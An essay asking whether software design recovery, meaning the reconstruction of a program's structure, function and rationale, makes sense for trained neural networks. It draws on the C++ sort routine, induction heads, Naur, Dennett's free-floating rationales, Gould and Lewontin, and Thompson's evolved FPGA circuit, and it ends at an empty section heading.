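# Whether design recovery makes sense for neural networks that no one designed

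## What does design recovery recover, and what is missing in a trained network?

Design recovery is a practice in software maintenance, where engineers often have to repair or extend code after the people who wrote it have left. When they have no reliable account of how a program was made, they reconstruct its design from the code and from other sources, such as old documents, knowledge of the field the program serves, and experience with similar programs. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal mechanisms by which a trained network produces its outputs, and many of them call this reverse engineering. However, nobody chose the weights for reasons, as programmers do when they write code, because an automatic procedure called training set them. Whether design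 recovery still makes sense for neural networks depends on which parts of the practice need a designer.

The standard vocabulary comes from *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* by Chikofsky and Cross (1990), who wanted to resolve conflicts in how researchers and vendors used the terms. A later IEEE Computer Society glossary, *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, reproduces their definitions. Reverse engineering means analyzing a system to identify its components and their relations, and to represent the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. It does not change the system. Design recovery is the subset of reverse engineering that adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to what the engineer observes. A domain is a problem area, such as payroll or income tax. Design recovery aims to recover everything a person needs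 to understand "what a program does, how it does it, why it does it".

*Design recovery for maintenance and reuse* (Biggerstaff, 1989) describes recovering a design from the code and from three sources outside the program: any existing design documents, personal experience, and general knowledge about the problem and its domain.

Readers rely heavily on the outside knowledge to understand a program. Rugaber's *Domain Analysis and Reverse Engineering* describes a thought experiment of Biggerstaff's in which every name in a program is replaced with a random one and the comments and indentation are removed. A human reader would find the result difficult if not impossible to understand, although a computer would run it as before. *Design Recovery and Automated Evolution*, a set of lecture slides from Queen's University, shows one short function with and without its meaningful names. In the stripped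 version, a function f0001 takes a number, passes it to a few similarly named functions and, if an entry in some table equals d0004, calls f0005. In the other version, the function is called change-window, the table entry is the state of a process, the constant is SUSPENDED and the last call is resume. From these names, a reader who has used a computer can see that switching to a window restarts the suspended process that belongs to it.

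The two versions have the same structure, but the names link the code to concepts people already have. In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster hold that understanding a program consists of making such links. They argue that this requires plausible reasoning, which means inferring a likely answer without proving it. Biggerstaff's prototype, Desire, worked this way. In Rugaber's description, it might store the concept "adjusted gross income" with the clue that programmers abbreviate it to AGI. It would search the code for such clues, look nearby for structure that fitted, and then ask the user to confirm the match.

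Design recovery produces an account of a system's structure, function and rationale. Structure is the parts of the system and how they connect. Function is what each part is for. Rationale is why the designers chose this design over another. In *The Representation Problem in Reverse Engineering*, Rugaber and Clayton make nearly the same division and tie it to jobs that maintainers do. An engineer repairing a fault needs to know the structure to find the fault among the program's computations. Extracting the business rules from an old information system requires knowing the program's function, or how it serves the business. Making a significant enhancement may require knowing the rationale for the program's structure.

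Of the three, rationale is the easiest to lose. Ornburn and Rugaber's *Recognition and Representation of Design Decisions* defines design as choosing among alternatives, usually on grounds such as efficiency or reliability. A full record would therefore include the reasons against the rejected options, but such records rarely survive. Ordinary design documents describe the combined result of many decisions rather than each decision, and programmers let the documents go out of date. When the original designers have left or no longer remember, slides from Queen's University list the remaining sources as comments, existing documents, and guessing. Course notes from the University of Washington warn that the recovered designs may not be the original ones, if explicit ones existed at all, which raises the question of whether a design needs anyone's intention behind it.

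### A sorting routine

A small example shows how the three differ. Quicksort picks one item from a list, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, then repeats this on each side until the list is sorted. Insertion sort goes through a list and slides each item into place among those it has already handled, which is slow on long lists and fast on short ones. The first sort function in the C++ standard library combined the two. According to *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing a similar function, the first C++ function applied quicksort until each piece had fewer than 16 items, then left those pieces unsorted until a final insertion sort.

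An engineer who finds this routine without comments can read its structure from the code: two procedures, a test that compares a length with 16, and the order in which the steps happen. To work out its function, the engineer also has to know what sorting is. It is then not hard to see that the last pass sorts the short stretches that quicksort left alone. The engineer can check this by deleting the last pass, which leaves the output in roughly the right order but with scrambled stretches. The engineer can't recover the rationale from the code, because quicksort alone would sort short pieces correctly and nothing there shows why the designer switched methods or chose 16.

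The reasons are in the literature. Sedgewick (1978), in *Implementing Quicksort Programs*, explains that quicksort is inefficient on small pieces and that its recursive form guarantees a great many of them. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Algorithms*, put this down to overhead. Sedgewick also weighs an alternative, sorting each small piece as soon as it appears, and finds the single pass at the end better, because the program then never has to store the small pieces for later. On his model machine, where one unit of time is one access to memory, the average time to sort $N$ items falls from about

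$$11.67\,N\ln N + 12.31\,N \quad\text{to}\quad 11.67\,N\ln N - 1.74\,N$$

which for 10,000 items is a saving of about 12 per cent. The best cutoff is 9 or 10, and anything between 6 and 15 does about as well.

So a reader with the right books can recover why there is a cutoff, but can only guess why it is 16. The reason may be that pieces of up to 15 items are at the very top of Sedgewick's flat range, that programmers like powers of two, or that somebody timed it on a computer of the day. The version of the library from LLVM, an open-source compiler project, used insertion sort on up to 30 items for simple data types, and Sedgewick and Wayne recommend a cutoff of about 10.

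Maintainers want the reasons behind a design because they have to decide what to keep. Ornburn and Rugaber's rule is to sustain an earlier decision unless the reasons for it have changed. If the cutoff exists to save overhead on old hardware, a maintainer with new hardware can time the routine again and move the cutoff. The reasons also matter for a later addition to the same function, made because quicksort becomes very slow on certain inputs. In a demonstration in *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond*, a deliberately misleading comparison function made the original routine do about four times as many comparisons each time the list doubled in length, up to 10,262,323 for a list of 6,400. Library developers therefore added a fallback that switches to heapsort, which has a guaranteed limit, once quicksort has split a list too many times. The Google engineers found that the fallback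 was used in only one call in several thousand, with no significant gain in speed. On that evidence alone, a maintainer might well delete it. But the fallback is there to handle rare hostile inputs and to meet the C++ standard's requirement, in place since the 2011 edition, that sorting stay fast in the worst case, and nobody could learn of either reason by watching ordinary runs.

Other effects of the routine had no reason behind them. The C++ standard does not guarantee the order in which the sort function leaves items that compare as equal, but a couple of thousand tests at Google depended on the order the old routine produced. Fixing them took around a year. Similarly, a faulty comparison function could work with 30 items and crash the program at 31, where LLVM's routine switched to quicksort. Nobody chose that cutoff to hide faulty comparison functions. The engineers could be fairly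 confident that both effects were accidents, because they had a written standard and knew what the cutoff was for.

### How training makes a network

The parts of a trained network have no written standard and no Sedgewick because of how the network is made. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these using its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

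Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. This is the training objective, the quantity that training pushes down or up. For a language model it is usually a loss, which depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token at place $t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39 on it, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss drops to 0.69. The procedure known as gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

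$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that people choose. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats this update on new batches of text, for billions of weights at once in a large model. Engineers usually add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the slope, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss drifts towards zero. From time to time they save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. Companies then train the network further on examples of good answers, or to increase a reward.

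The update rule changes each weight according to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight at that moment. It doesn't refer to parts of the network or to jobs those parts might have. Training also has no step at which someone compares two arrangements of the network and records why one was rejected, which is what a design decision would have to be in Ornburn and Rugaber's sense.

### What people decide and what training settles

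People still decide a great deal, and for some of it they have reasons on record.

| Item | Who or what settles it | Where a reason might be found |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: kinds, number and size of layers | People | Published papers, internal experiments |
| Training objective | People | The same |
| Data: which texts, and in what proportions | People choose the collection; its authors wrote the contents | Notes on how the developers filtered and mixed it |
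| Optimiser: version of gradient descent, learning rate, weight decay | People | Trial runs |
| Intended behaviour | People | Published statements such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution |
| Which checkpoint to release | People, from test results | Evaluation reports |
| Starting weights | A random-number generator, within limits that people set | Nowhere, for any single weight |
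| Final weights, what each part responds to, how the parts combine | Training | Nowhere, unless the items above supply one |

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers. They write that humans do not design a network's capabilities, and that developers "only need to design the training process". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly write that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

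The statements of intended behaviour come closest to a software specification. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how a model ought to behave and give reasons for much of it. But in ordinary software, a chain of decisions connects the specification to the code. Ornburn and Rugaber treat each design decision as a transformation of a higher-level version of the program into a lower-level one. For a network, people still make decisions when they turn the document into examples and rewards, but nobody decides the many weight updates that follow. A sentence in the constitution may well have affected the weights, but no one chose which weights would carry it out.

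People can decide something about a network's internal arrangement, though not what any particular part will do. Sharkey and colleagues review methods that push training towards networks whose parts are easier to separate, for instance by encouraging weights of exactly zero, or by giving neurons positions in an imaginary space and favouring connections between neighbours. Many attempts to make a network's internal activity interpretable from the start have reduced its performance.

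Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know a trained network's weights and architecture exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene at any point, yet still do not understand it. So they are missing something other than data about the network. In this respect, the network resembles Biggerstaff's stripped program, which is complete and runs well but contains no meaningful names. Unlike the network, the program once had such names, and a former colleague might remember them.

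### The induction head

Engineers designed part of how attention works in language models, and training determines the rest. Most language models are transformers, networks that rely on attention layers, each containing several heads. At every position in the text, a head scores that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. Engineers designed this procedure and published their reasons for it, but training sets the weights that determine which positions a given head scores highly and what information it takes from them.

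Many trained transformers contain attention heads that researchers call induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Suppose a model splits the surname Ornburn into the tokens "Orn" and "burn", and the name was very rare in its training data. The first time "Orn" appears, the model has little basis for predicting "burn". The second time, the induction head makes "burn" the likely next token, although the model may have learned nothing else about the name.

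In the usual account, predicting "burn" takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it, so the position that holds "burn" now also carries the information "comes after Orn". At the second "Orn", the induction head, which is in a later layer, finds the position that carries "comes after Orn" and passes its token, "burn", on to the prediction. The two heads and the connection between them make a circuit, a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

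Researchers test such accounts by ablation, which means switching off a part, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average, and seeing what changes. If the model can no longer continue repeated sequences once the earlier head is off, but can still do most other things, then that head contributes to continuing them. Deleting the insertion-sort pass from the C++ routine is the same test. In both cases, a part can seem to do nothing because the chosen inputs never use it. For example, someone who deleted the heapsort fallback and then sorted a few hundred ordinary lists would see no change.

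For the induction head, researchers can describe the structure and what the head contributes to the network's predictions, which is at least a modest kind of function. The parallel to sorting fails when it comes to rationale. People designed attention layers, but no one designed a head that finds the earlier "A B" and predicts "B", and no one compared it with other ways of exploiting repetition and rejected them. The head does lower the loss on text that repeats itself. That looks like a reason for it to be there, but it would take experiments on training to show whether it explains why the head formed.

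### What mechanistic interpretability aims to recover

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering, which they think apply to engines, software and neural networks alike. Researchers break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, they have to improve either the hypotheses or the division into parts.

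Breaking the network down is meant to recover its structure. This is harder than in software, where files and functions give the engineer an initial division. The obvious units of a network are its neurons, heads and layers, but these are poor choices. A single neuron, for example, often responds to several unrelated things. Software has a mild form of this problem, which seems to be normal in networks. Ornburn and Rugaber describe components whose elements are scattered through the text of a program, and loops in which a programmer has interleaved two computations to save effort. They note that readers of the code have trouble with both.

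The most popular remedy is sparse dictionary learning. Researchers train a second, simpler network to re-express the first one's activity as a combination of elements ("latents") from a long list, with only a few active at a time. This loses information. When researchers passed the internal activity of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, through a dictionary with 16 million latents, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The latents also depend on the text used to find them. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas dictionaries trained on chat had one. An inherited program's list of functions stays the same whichever files an engineer runs it on. Engineers can therefore recover this structure with little effort, whereas any structure researchers find in a network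 is already partly a hypothesis.

To describe a part of the network, researchers try to identify its function. They look for what activates the part, what its activation does downstream, or preferably both. Sharkey and colleagues insist that the answers are only candidates until someone has tested them. This is concept assignment again, and it again requires domain knowledge, because the researcher has to name what the part responds to. A related approach, concept-based interpretability, starts from a list of human concepts and looks for parts of the network that match them, much as Desire started from "adjusted gross income".

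Expectations based on human methods can mislead researchers studying a trained network. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person might do this with simple carries. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Knowledge of tax law helps people understand a tax program because the programmers had to think about tax law when they wrote it, but researchers have no similar reason to expect a network to do arithmetic the way people do.

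Testing checks the first two steps and produces nothing further. None of the three steps is meant to recover rationale. The review defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, which doesn't require rationale either. Someone could meet that standard for the C++ sort function without learning why the cutoff is 16. By the 1990 definitions, this is reverse engineering. It shares some of design recovery's reliance on outside knowledge but leaves out its last question, which is why the design was chosen.

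Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to that question. They use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, the highest of which concerns the goal of a computation and why the computation is appropriate to it. Yet an answer at that level can fit several mechanisms equally well. "It exploits repetition in the text" would be true of an induction head and of any other mechanism that did the same job differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention research on how a network's structure emerges during training, but as a possible way to find better parts.

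## Can a system have design reasons that nobody had in mind?

If a design rationale is a record of what a designer was thinking, trained networks have none, and the last part of design recovery, finding the rationale, is impossible for them. But a rationale may not have to be such a record. Software engineers often write down reasons that no programmer had at the time, and biologists explain why an eye has a lens without supposing that anybody thought of it. Some engineers and philosophers conclude that design recovery never depended on a designer's actual thoughts. Their opponents reply that the understanding of a design is in its designers' heads and is lost when they leave, or that without a designer nothing stops an analyst from inventing reasons.

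### Reasons that programmers add afterwards

In practice, a recovered design often differs from the original, though the University of Washington notes mention this possibility only in passing. Ornburn and Rugaber give an example in *Resolving Conflicts between Expected and Actual Software Designs*, where they studied the software of a device that carries telephone service from a switching centre to homes and businesses. Its developers had not systematically archived their design documents in the early years. The code covered several separate scenarios for testing line cards, the components that connect to subscribers' telephone lines. In their recovered design, Ornburn and Rugaber replaced these scenarios with one general test procedure, which quite possibly none of the developers had ever thought of.

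Ornburn and Rugaber think a recovered design has to improve on the actual one if anyone is to follow it, and that it will inevitably reflect the preferences of the engineer who does the analysis. They therefore require a list of the decisions that would turn the recovered design back into the actual code. The list gets long and complicated when the code is messy, but it ties the recovered design to the program as well as to the engineer's taste.

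Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, recommend that designers do something similar to their own programs. They argue that nobody has ever developed a system by deriving each step from a statement of requirements, and that probably nobody ever will. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and many relevant facts emerge only during the work. Programmers who then have to backtrack try to save what they have already written. They also reuse favourite ideas from earlier projects, or take code from another project because it is cheaper. Parnas and Clements therefore advise programmers to fake a rational process by writing the documents they would have produced if they had worked in the ideal order, and to rewrite any document that a later change makes wrong as though the change had been part of the original design.

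They defend this by comparison with mathematics. Mathematicians seldom publish the first proof they find, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not how somebody discovered it. The comparison is good, within limits. Sedgewick's argument that quicksort wastes effort on small pieces is a good reason for having a cutoff, even if the programmer who added one was copying a colleague. *Rational design process*, a University of Washington lecture slide, makes the same point that a design can have reasons even if the process behind it was muddled. It adds that if nobody can write the idealised account afterwards, the design probably lacks clarity.

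However, the faked account still draws on what people wanted and did. Parnas and Clements start from a requirements document, which sets out what would make the program acceptable to the customer. Without it, nobody could justify any of the later steps. They also depart from the idealised account by recording every alternative the designers considered and why they rejected it. These records must be historically accurate, because a maintainer who wonders whether somebody has already tried a different method needs to know what really happened, not a plausible reconstruction. Parnas and Clements separate the justification of a program from the order in which people arrived at it, but not from people altogether.

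### What the programmers knew

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, gives the main argument from software that the designers' own understanding matters. He describes a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions, written by group A. Group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. The additions would have worked as patches but destroyed the power and simplicity of the original structure. Members of group A immediately saw the problem each time and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over group B's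 compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

Naur concludes that programmers build a "theory", a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what in the world each part corresponds to and why each part is the way it is. When users want something new, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur thinks that rules can't capture this sense of resemblance, any more than they can capture how faces or tunes resemble each other, and that documents therefore can't convey it. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the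 program keeps running and producing useful results. He calls reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

This claim is stronger than Naur's evidence, which is the compiler and one other case, a monitoring system for factories whose long-serving programmers could clear up faults that baffled its operators. In both cases capable people with good documents missed things, but that doesn't show that nobody could have found them. Naur also says that revival is costly, and that the new team may end up with a theory that differs from the original authors' and doesn't quite fit the text. He seems to mean that no one can get the original theory back, although a new team can build some theory of the program. He advises throwing the old text away and letting the team start afresh.

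A trained network never had an original theory, so researchers can't fail to recover one, but they also have no group A to tell them at a glance that they have misread the structure. They can still use Naur's test of whether someone has a theory, which is how well that person copes with a demand for change. The test is difficult, but it doesn't require the system to have had an author. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour at first, and that some of these do lasting damage. A researcher who claims to understand part of a network should be able to alter it, predict the result, and say which of two apparently equivalent alterations will cause trouble elsewhere.

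### Dennett on what things are for

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most general argument that reasons can exist without anyone having had them. He starts from a distinction he introduced in 1971, which *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) summarises. In the physical stance, one explains a system by the physical interactions of its parts, and in the intentional stance, by its beliefs and goals. In the design stance, which lies between these two, one predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it does what it is for. A programmer who calls the C++ sort function takes the design stance, expecting a sorted list without tracing the comparisons it makes. The prediction can fail if the function has a fault or if the programmer is wrong about what it is for.

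To use the design stance, one must first find out what a thing is for. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that people do this mainly by working out what it would be good at. His best example is the Antikythera mechanism, a complicated set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Nobody could ask the maker whether it was a clock, a device for moving a statue or something else. Scholars calculated how fast the wheels would turn and found that the mechanism would have accurately represented the planets' motions as the Greeks knew them. Dennett takes the fact that it would have made a good planetarium as proof that it was one.

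He also describes a dispute over the cerce, a device medieval builders used to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable support. John Fitchen replied that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template.

Dennett therefore thinks that the inventor of a thing is just another user, with useful but fallible knowledge of it. Someone who sets out to make a new kind of alarm clock may end up with a paperweight. Turing and von Neumann might have disowned the use of their machine for word processing, but computers do it very well. Dennett doesn't give current users the final say either, since they can also be wrong about what a thing will turn out to be useful for. He imagines a robot whose design has changed in response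 to its surroundings, in ways its makers didn't foresee and can no longer decipher. He would still consult the makers, but someone who studied what now helps or harms the robot might interpret it better than they could. Dennett was writing in 1990, but the makers' position is fairly similar to that of a company that has trained a language model.

But the examples support a weaker conclusion than Dennett's. Fitchen's point about irregularities is about the traces a certain use would have left, which are ordinary historical evidence, rather than what the cerce would have been good at. The planetarium interpretation depended on knowing what Greek astronomers believed. Critics of Dennett draw on psychology and archaeology to argue that people interpreting artifacts do rely on what the makers intended, and often couldn't choose between uses otherwise.

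An engineer could work out by reasoning alone what the heapsort fallback in the C++ sort function is good for, but not that the C++ standard requires it. A maintainer deciding whether to delete the fallback would therefore be unwise to ignore the record of how it was developed, although Dennett claims that ignoring such records can give people more reliable accounts of an artifact's function.

### Reasons without a reasoner

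Dennett's argument matters most for neural networks where he extends it to natural selection. Suppose a species of bird lays four eggs. A biologist who assumes there is a good reason for this can ask what would make three too few and five too many. To use invented figures, if each chick in a brood of three has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, the parents raise 1.8 chicks on average. With four chicks at 50 per cent they raise 2.0, and with five at 38 per cent they raise 1.9. Four is best because a fifth chick leaves less food for the others, which reduces the number of them that survive by more than the extra chick adds. No bird worked this out, but birds that happened to lay four eggs left more descendants than the others, and those descendants are the birds biologists now see.

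Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains why a design exists even though nobody ever represented it. The idea is also central to his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He imagines a world in which engineers have secretly been redesigning organisms for ages, and asks whether its biologists could tell. Perhaps they could not if the engineers hid their work. Martian biologists given a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah might well guess from the hen's neglect of her eggs that someone had bred her, but they might also mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings. All the biologists Dennett consulted agreed that there are no sure marks of artificial selection. The Martians could still discover what the cheetah's legs are good for, so Dennett argues that one can confirm a design's rationale without knowing whether anyone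 ever thought of it.

If this is right, the lack of a designer doesn't by itself rule out design reasons in a neural network. But the reason for a bird's clutch size is more than a biologist's interpretation, because birds with other clutch sizes existed and did worse. Gradient descent adjusts one network and never compares two finished ones, so it is not obviously similar enough to natural selection to produce such reasons.

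### The charge of storytelling

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of looking for a purpose in every trait. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the round arches that support a dome. The mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted them, but any dome built on round arches would have them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists treated organisms as collections of separate traits, made up an advantage for each, counted a plausible story as a success, and replaced any story that failed with another.

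Dennett accepts that anyone can make up such a story and that being plausible doesn't make it true, but he replies that the story has consequences biologists can check. If the reason for four eggs is food, broods of five should produce fewer surviving chicks than broods of four. Suppose that biologists add an egg to some nests and find that 45 per cent of the chicks in broods of five survive. That is an average of 2.25 chicks, more than broods of four produce, so the prediction fails. Dennett's biologist then asks what the calculation left out, rather than concluding that the birds are badly designed. Perhaps raising five chicks exhausts the parents, so that they raise fewer the next year. Biologists can test this new claim by following the same parents for another season. On this view, assuming good design is a way to find out what problem the organism faces, and biologists learn the most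 when a prediction based on that assumption fails.

This answers the charge that the individual stories are untestable, but not the complaint about replacing them. The biologist still responds to each failed prediction by looking for another reason, and Dennett gives no rule for when to stop and accept that there isn't one. For example, an engineer who was sure that every effect of the C++ routines had a purpose could spend a long time looking for a reason to tolerate faulty comparison functions on short lists.

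Dennett insists that there is "no stable intermediate position" and that anyone who says eyes are for seeing has already accepted that selection favours features for what they do. Even if he is right, accepting this doesn't commit anyone to finding a reason for every feature. Many philosophers now distinguish as many as seven kinds of adaptationism and treat them as independent, which would allow someone to use Dennett's method while staying neutral about how much selection explains. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, replies that the kinds are only superficially independent, and that there is really one kind, which treats adaptation as the big question in evolutionary biology and natural selection as the big answer. If she is right, it will be harder to apply the method to networks without also accepting some claim about what training explains.

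Fodor raises a different difficulty in *Against Darwinism*. He argues that even if everyone agrees that catching flies is an adaptation in frogs, nothing about the behaviour's purpose follows directly. Even a correct history of selection needs a further step to establish what the behaviour is for, and philosophers have developed theories of function to try to supply it.

### Good design without a history

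Much of this dispute is about why a feature exists. Green, Levy and Bechtel (2015) point out in *Design sans adaptation* that some biologists use engineering reasoning to explain instead how an organism's parts are organised so that it works. They cite the biologist George Lauder, who defines design as the organisation of a structure "in relation to an hypothesized function" and keeps the word "adaptation" for features that natural selection produced.

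One of their cases is *Optimality in the Development of Intestinal Crypts* (Itzkovitz, Blat and colleagues, 2012). Crypts are small pits in the lining of the gut. Each contains long-lived stem cells and the shorter-lived cells they produce, and an adult crypt keeps the two in fixed proportions. A stem cell can divide symmetrically, into two stem cells, or asymmetrically, into one stem cell and one other cell. Itzkovitz and colleagues used optimal control theory, which engineers use to find the best way to steer a system over time, to work out which schedule of divisions would complete a crypt fastest. The fastest schedule makes all the stem cells first and then switches abruptly to producing the other cells.

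A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a crypt begins with one stem cell, needs 8 stem cells and 24 others, and all its stem cells divide once a day. Three days of symmetric division give 2, 4 and then 8 stem cells. Three days of asymmetric division then give 8 other cells a day, so the crypt is complete on day 6. If the first stem cell spends day 1 making a single ordinary cell, the 8 stem cells are not ready until day 4, and the crypt isn't complete until day 7. Making stem cells first is faster because they can then produce more cells. Itzkovitz and colleagues then looked at infant mice and found small crypts made up entirely of stem cells. As the crypts grew, stem cells became a minority.

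As Green and colleagues note, this study neither tests an evolutionary hypothesis about crypts nor suggests how to test one. It shows that the schedule is the fastest available and that mice follow it. The explanation of why the schedule is fast is correct whether selection favoured speed or the schedule results from some other feature of growing tissue.

This looks like the intermediate position that Dennett said was not stable, and it recovers a real part of design rationale. Parnas and Clements wanted designers to record why they had rejected each alternative. Here the analysts supply the alternatives and show that they are worse, as physiologists do when they explain a lung by comparing a real animal with an imaginary one that has a different lung. A maintainer could use such an account to predict what a change would make worse. But the analysts also chose the goal, which was to minimise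 time. If they had asked how to limit copying errors in the stem cells, a different schedule might have been best. The match with real mice is a good reason to take speed seriously as a goal, but the same schedule might also be best for other goals. Finding out why mice have this schedule still requires studying its history.

### An electronic circuit that nobody designed

The positions are easier to compare on an artifact that has a known task and no designer. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells that can each carry out a simple logical operation. A computer can set what each cell does and which of its neighbours it takes signals from. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified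 a complete circuit.

The circuit had to tell two tones apart by holding its output at one voltage when the input signal alternated 1,000 times a second and at another when it alternated 10,000 times a second. This is easy with a clock or a few outside components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

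Thompson started with 50 random strings and used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured the output voltage added up over each burst, $i_t$. With $S_1$ for the five slow bursts and $S_{10}$ for the five fast ones, the score was proportional to

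$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Thompson had adjusted the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining strings, with a preference for high scorers, and by flipping a few bits at random.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. The circuits had clearly improved by generation 650. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last occasional spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on something else in the meantime.

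He then tried to find out how the final circuit worked. First he traced every path by which a signal could reach the output and removed the cells that were not on any of them, which left about half. Next he used a form of ablation, in which a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still performed as well. Repeating this built up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. According to Science Frontiers (1998), a digest of scientific oddities, the circuit needed 32 cells.

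Some of the necessary cells were ones Thompson had removed in the first step. They had no path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. In one corner of the array, holding any single cell constant made too little difference for the program to detect, but holding them all constant made the circuit noticeably worse. For these cells, Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

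The design stance works for the circuit as a whole, since anyone who assumes that it tells the two tones apart will predict its output correctly. This depends on Thompson, who chose the task and wrote the scoring formula. The formula uses the absolute value of the difference between the outputs for the two tones, so it gives no reason for the output to be higher for one than the other. The output was higher for the slow tone for much of the run, and by generation 2,800 it was higher for the fast one. An analyst with only the finished chip might have looked for a purpose in the fast tone's higher output.

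The design stance doesn't work for the cells. Thompson explains that the gates were not computing logical functions of zeros and ones, as a digital engineer would assume. A gate is a small group of transistors that behaves like logic only when engineers follow certain rules in connecting it, and the score did not enforce those rules. Earlier in the run, the circuit produced waveforms that he thought would seem absurd to a digital designer. At this level he had to fall back on the physical stance.

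Dennett could still say that the unconnected cells have a free-floating rationale, since circuits that lacked their effect would have scored lower. But he could say the same of any cell whose removal lowers the score, and this doesn't distinguish one arrangement from another. Gould and Lewontin would add that even if the final circuit needs a cell, that doesn't show that the search kept the cell for its effect. The approach of Green and colleagues doesn't help much, because nobody can show that an arrangement is better than the alternatives without first knowing what it does. The biologists in the crypt study already understood the two kinds of division when they asked which order was best, but nobody could explain the reasons for the design of Thompson's circuit before working out its mechanism.

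Thompson and his colleague Layzell returned to the problem in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, where they asked whether engineers need to understand such circuits at all. They argued that engineers can settle some useful questions about a very strange circuit without fully understanding how it works. For example, if engineers know some of the ways it can fail, they can surround it with simpler circuitry that detects a failure and resets it to a safe state. Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators, also reported in 2002 that it was difficult to work out exactly how their circuits functioned. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), this was true even of many of the circuits that kept to the rules.

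Thompson set up the process but had no theory of what it produced, which would not have surprised Naur. Thompson knew the full configuration, the scoring formula and the history of the run, and he could intervene on any cell. Researchers who study neural networks have much the same advantages. They also have one he lacked, because a network's output follows from its weights by arithmetic. A part with no path to the output therefore can't affect it, and when ablating a part changes the output, the cause lies somewhere in connections the researcher can list.

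## Does training give a network's parts functions, as selection gives them to organs?

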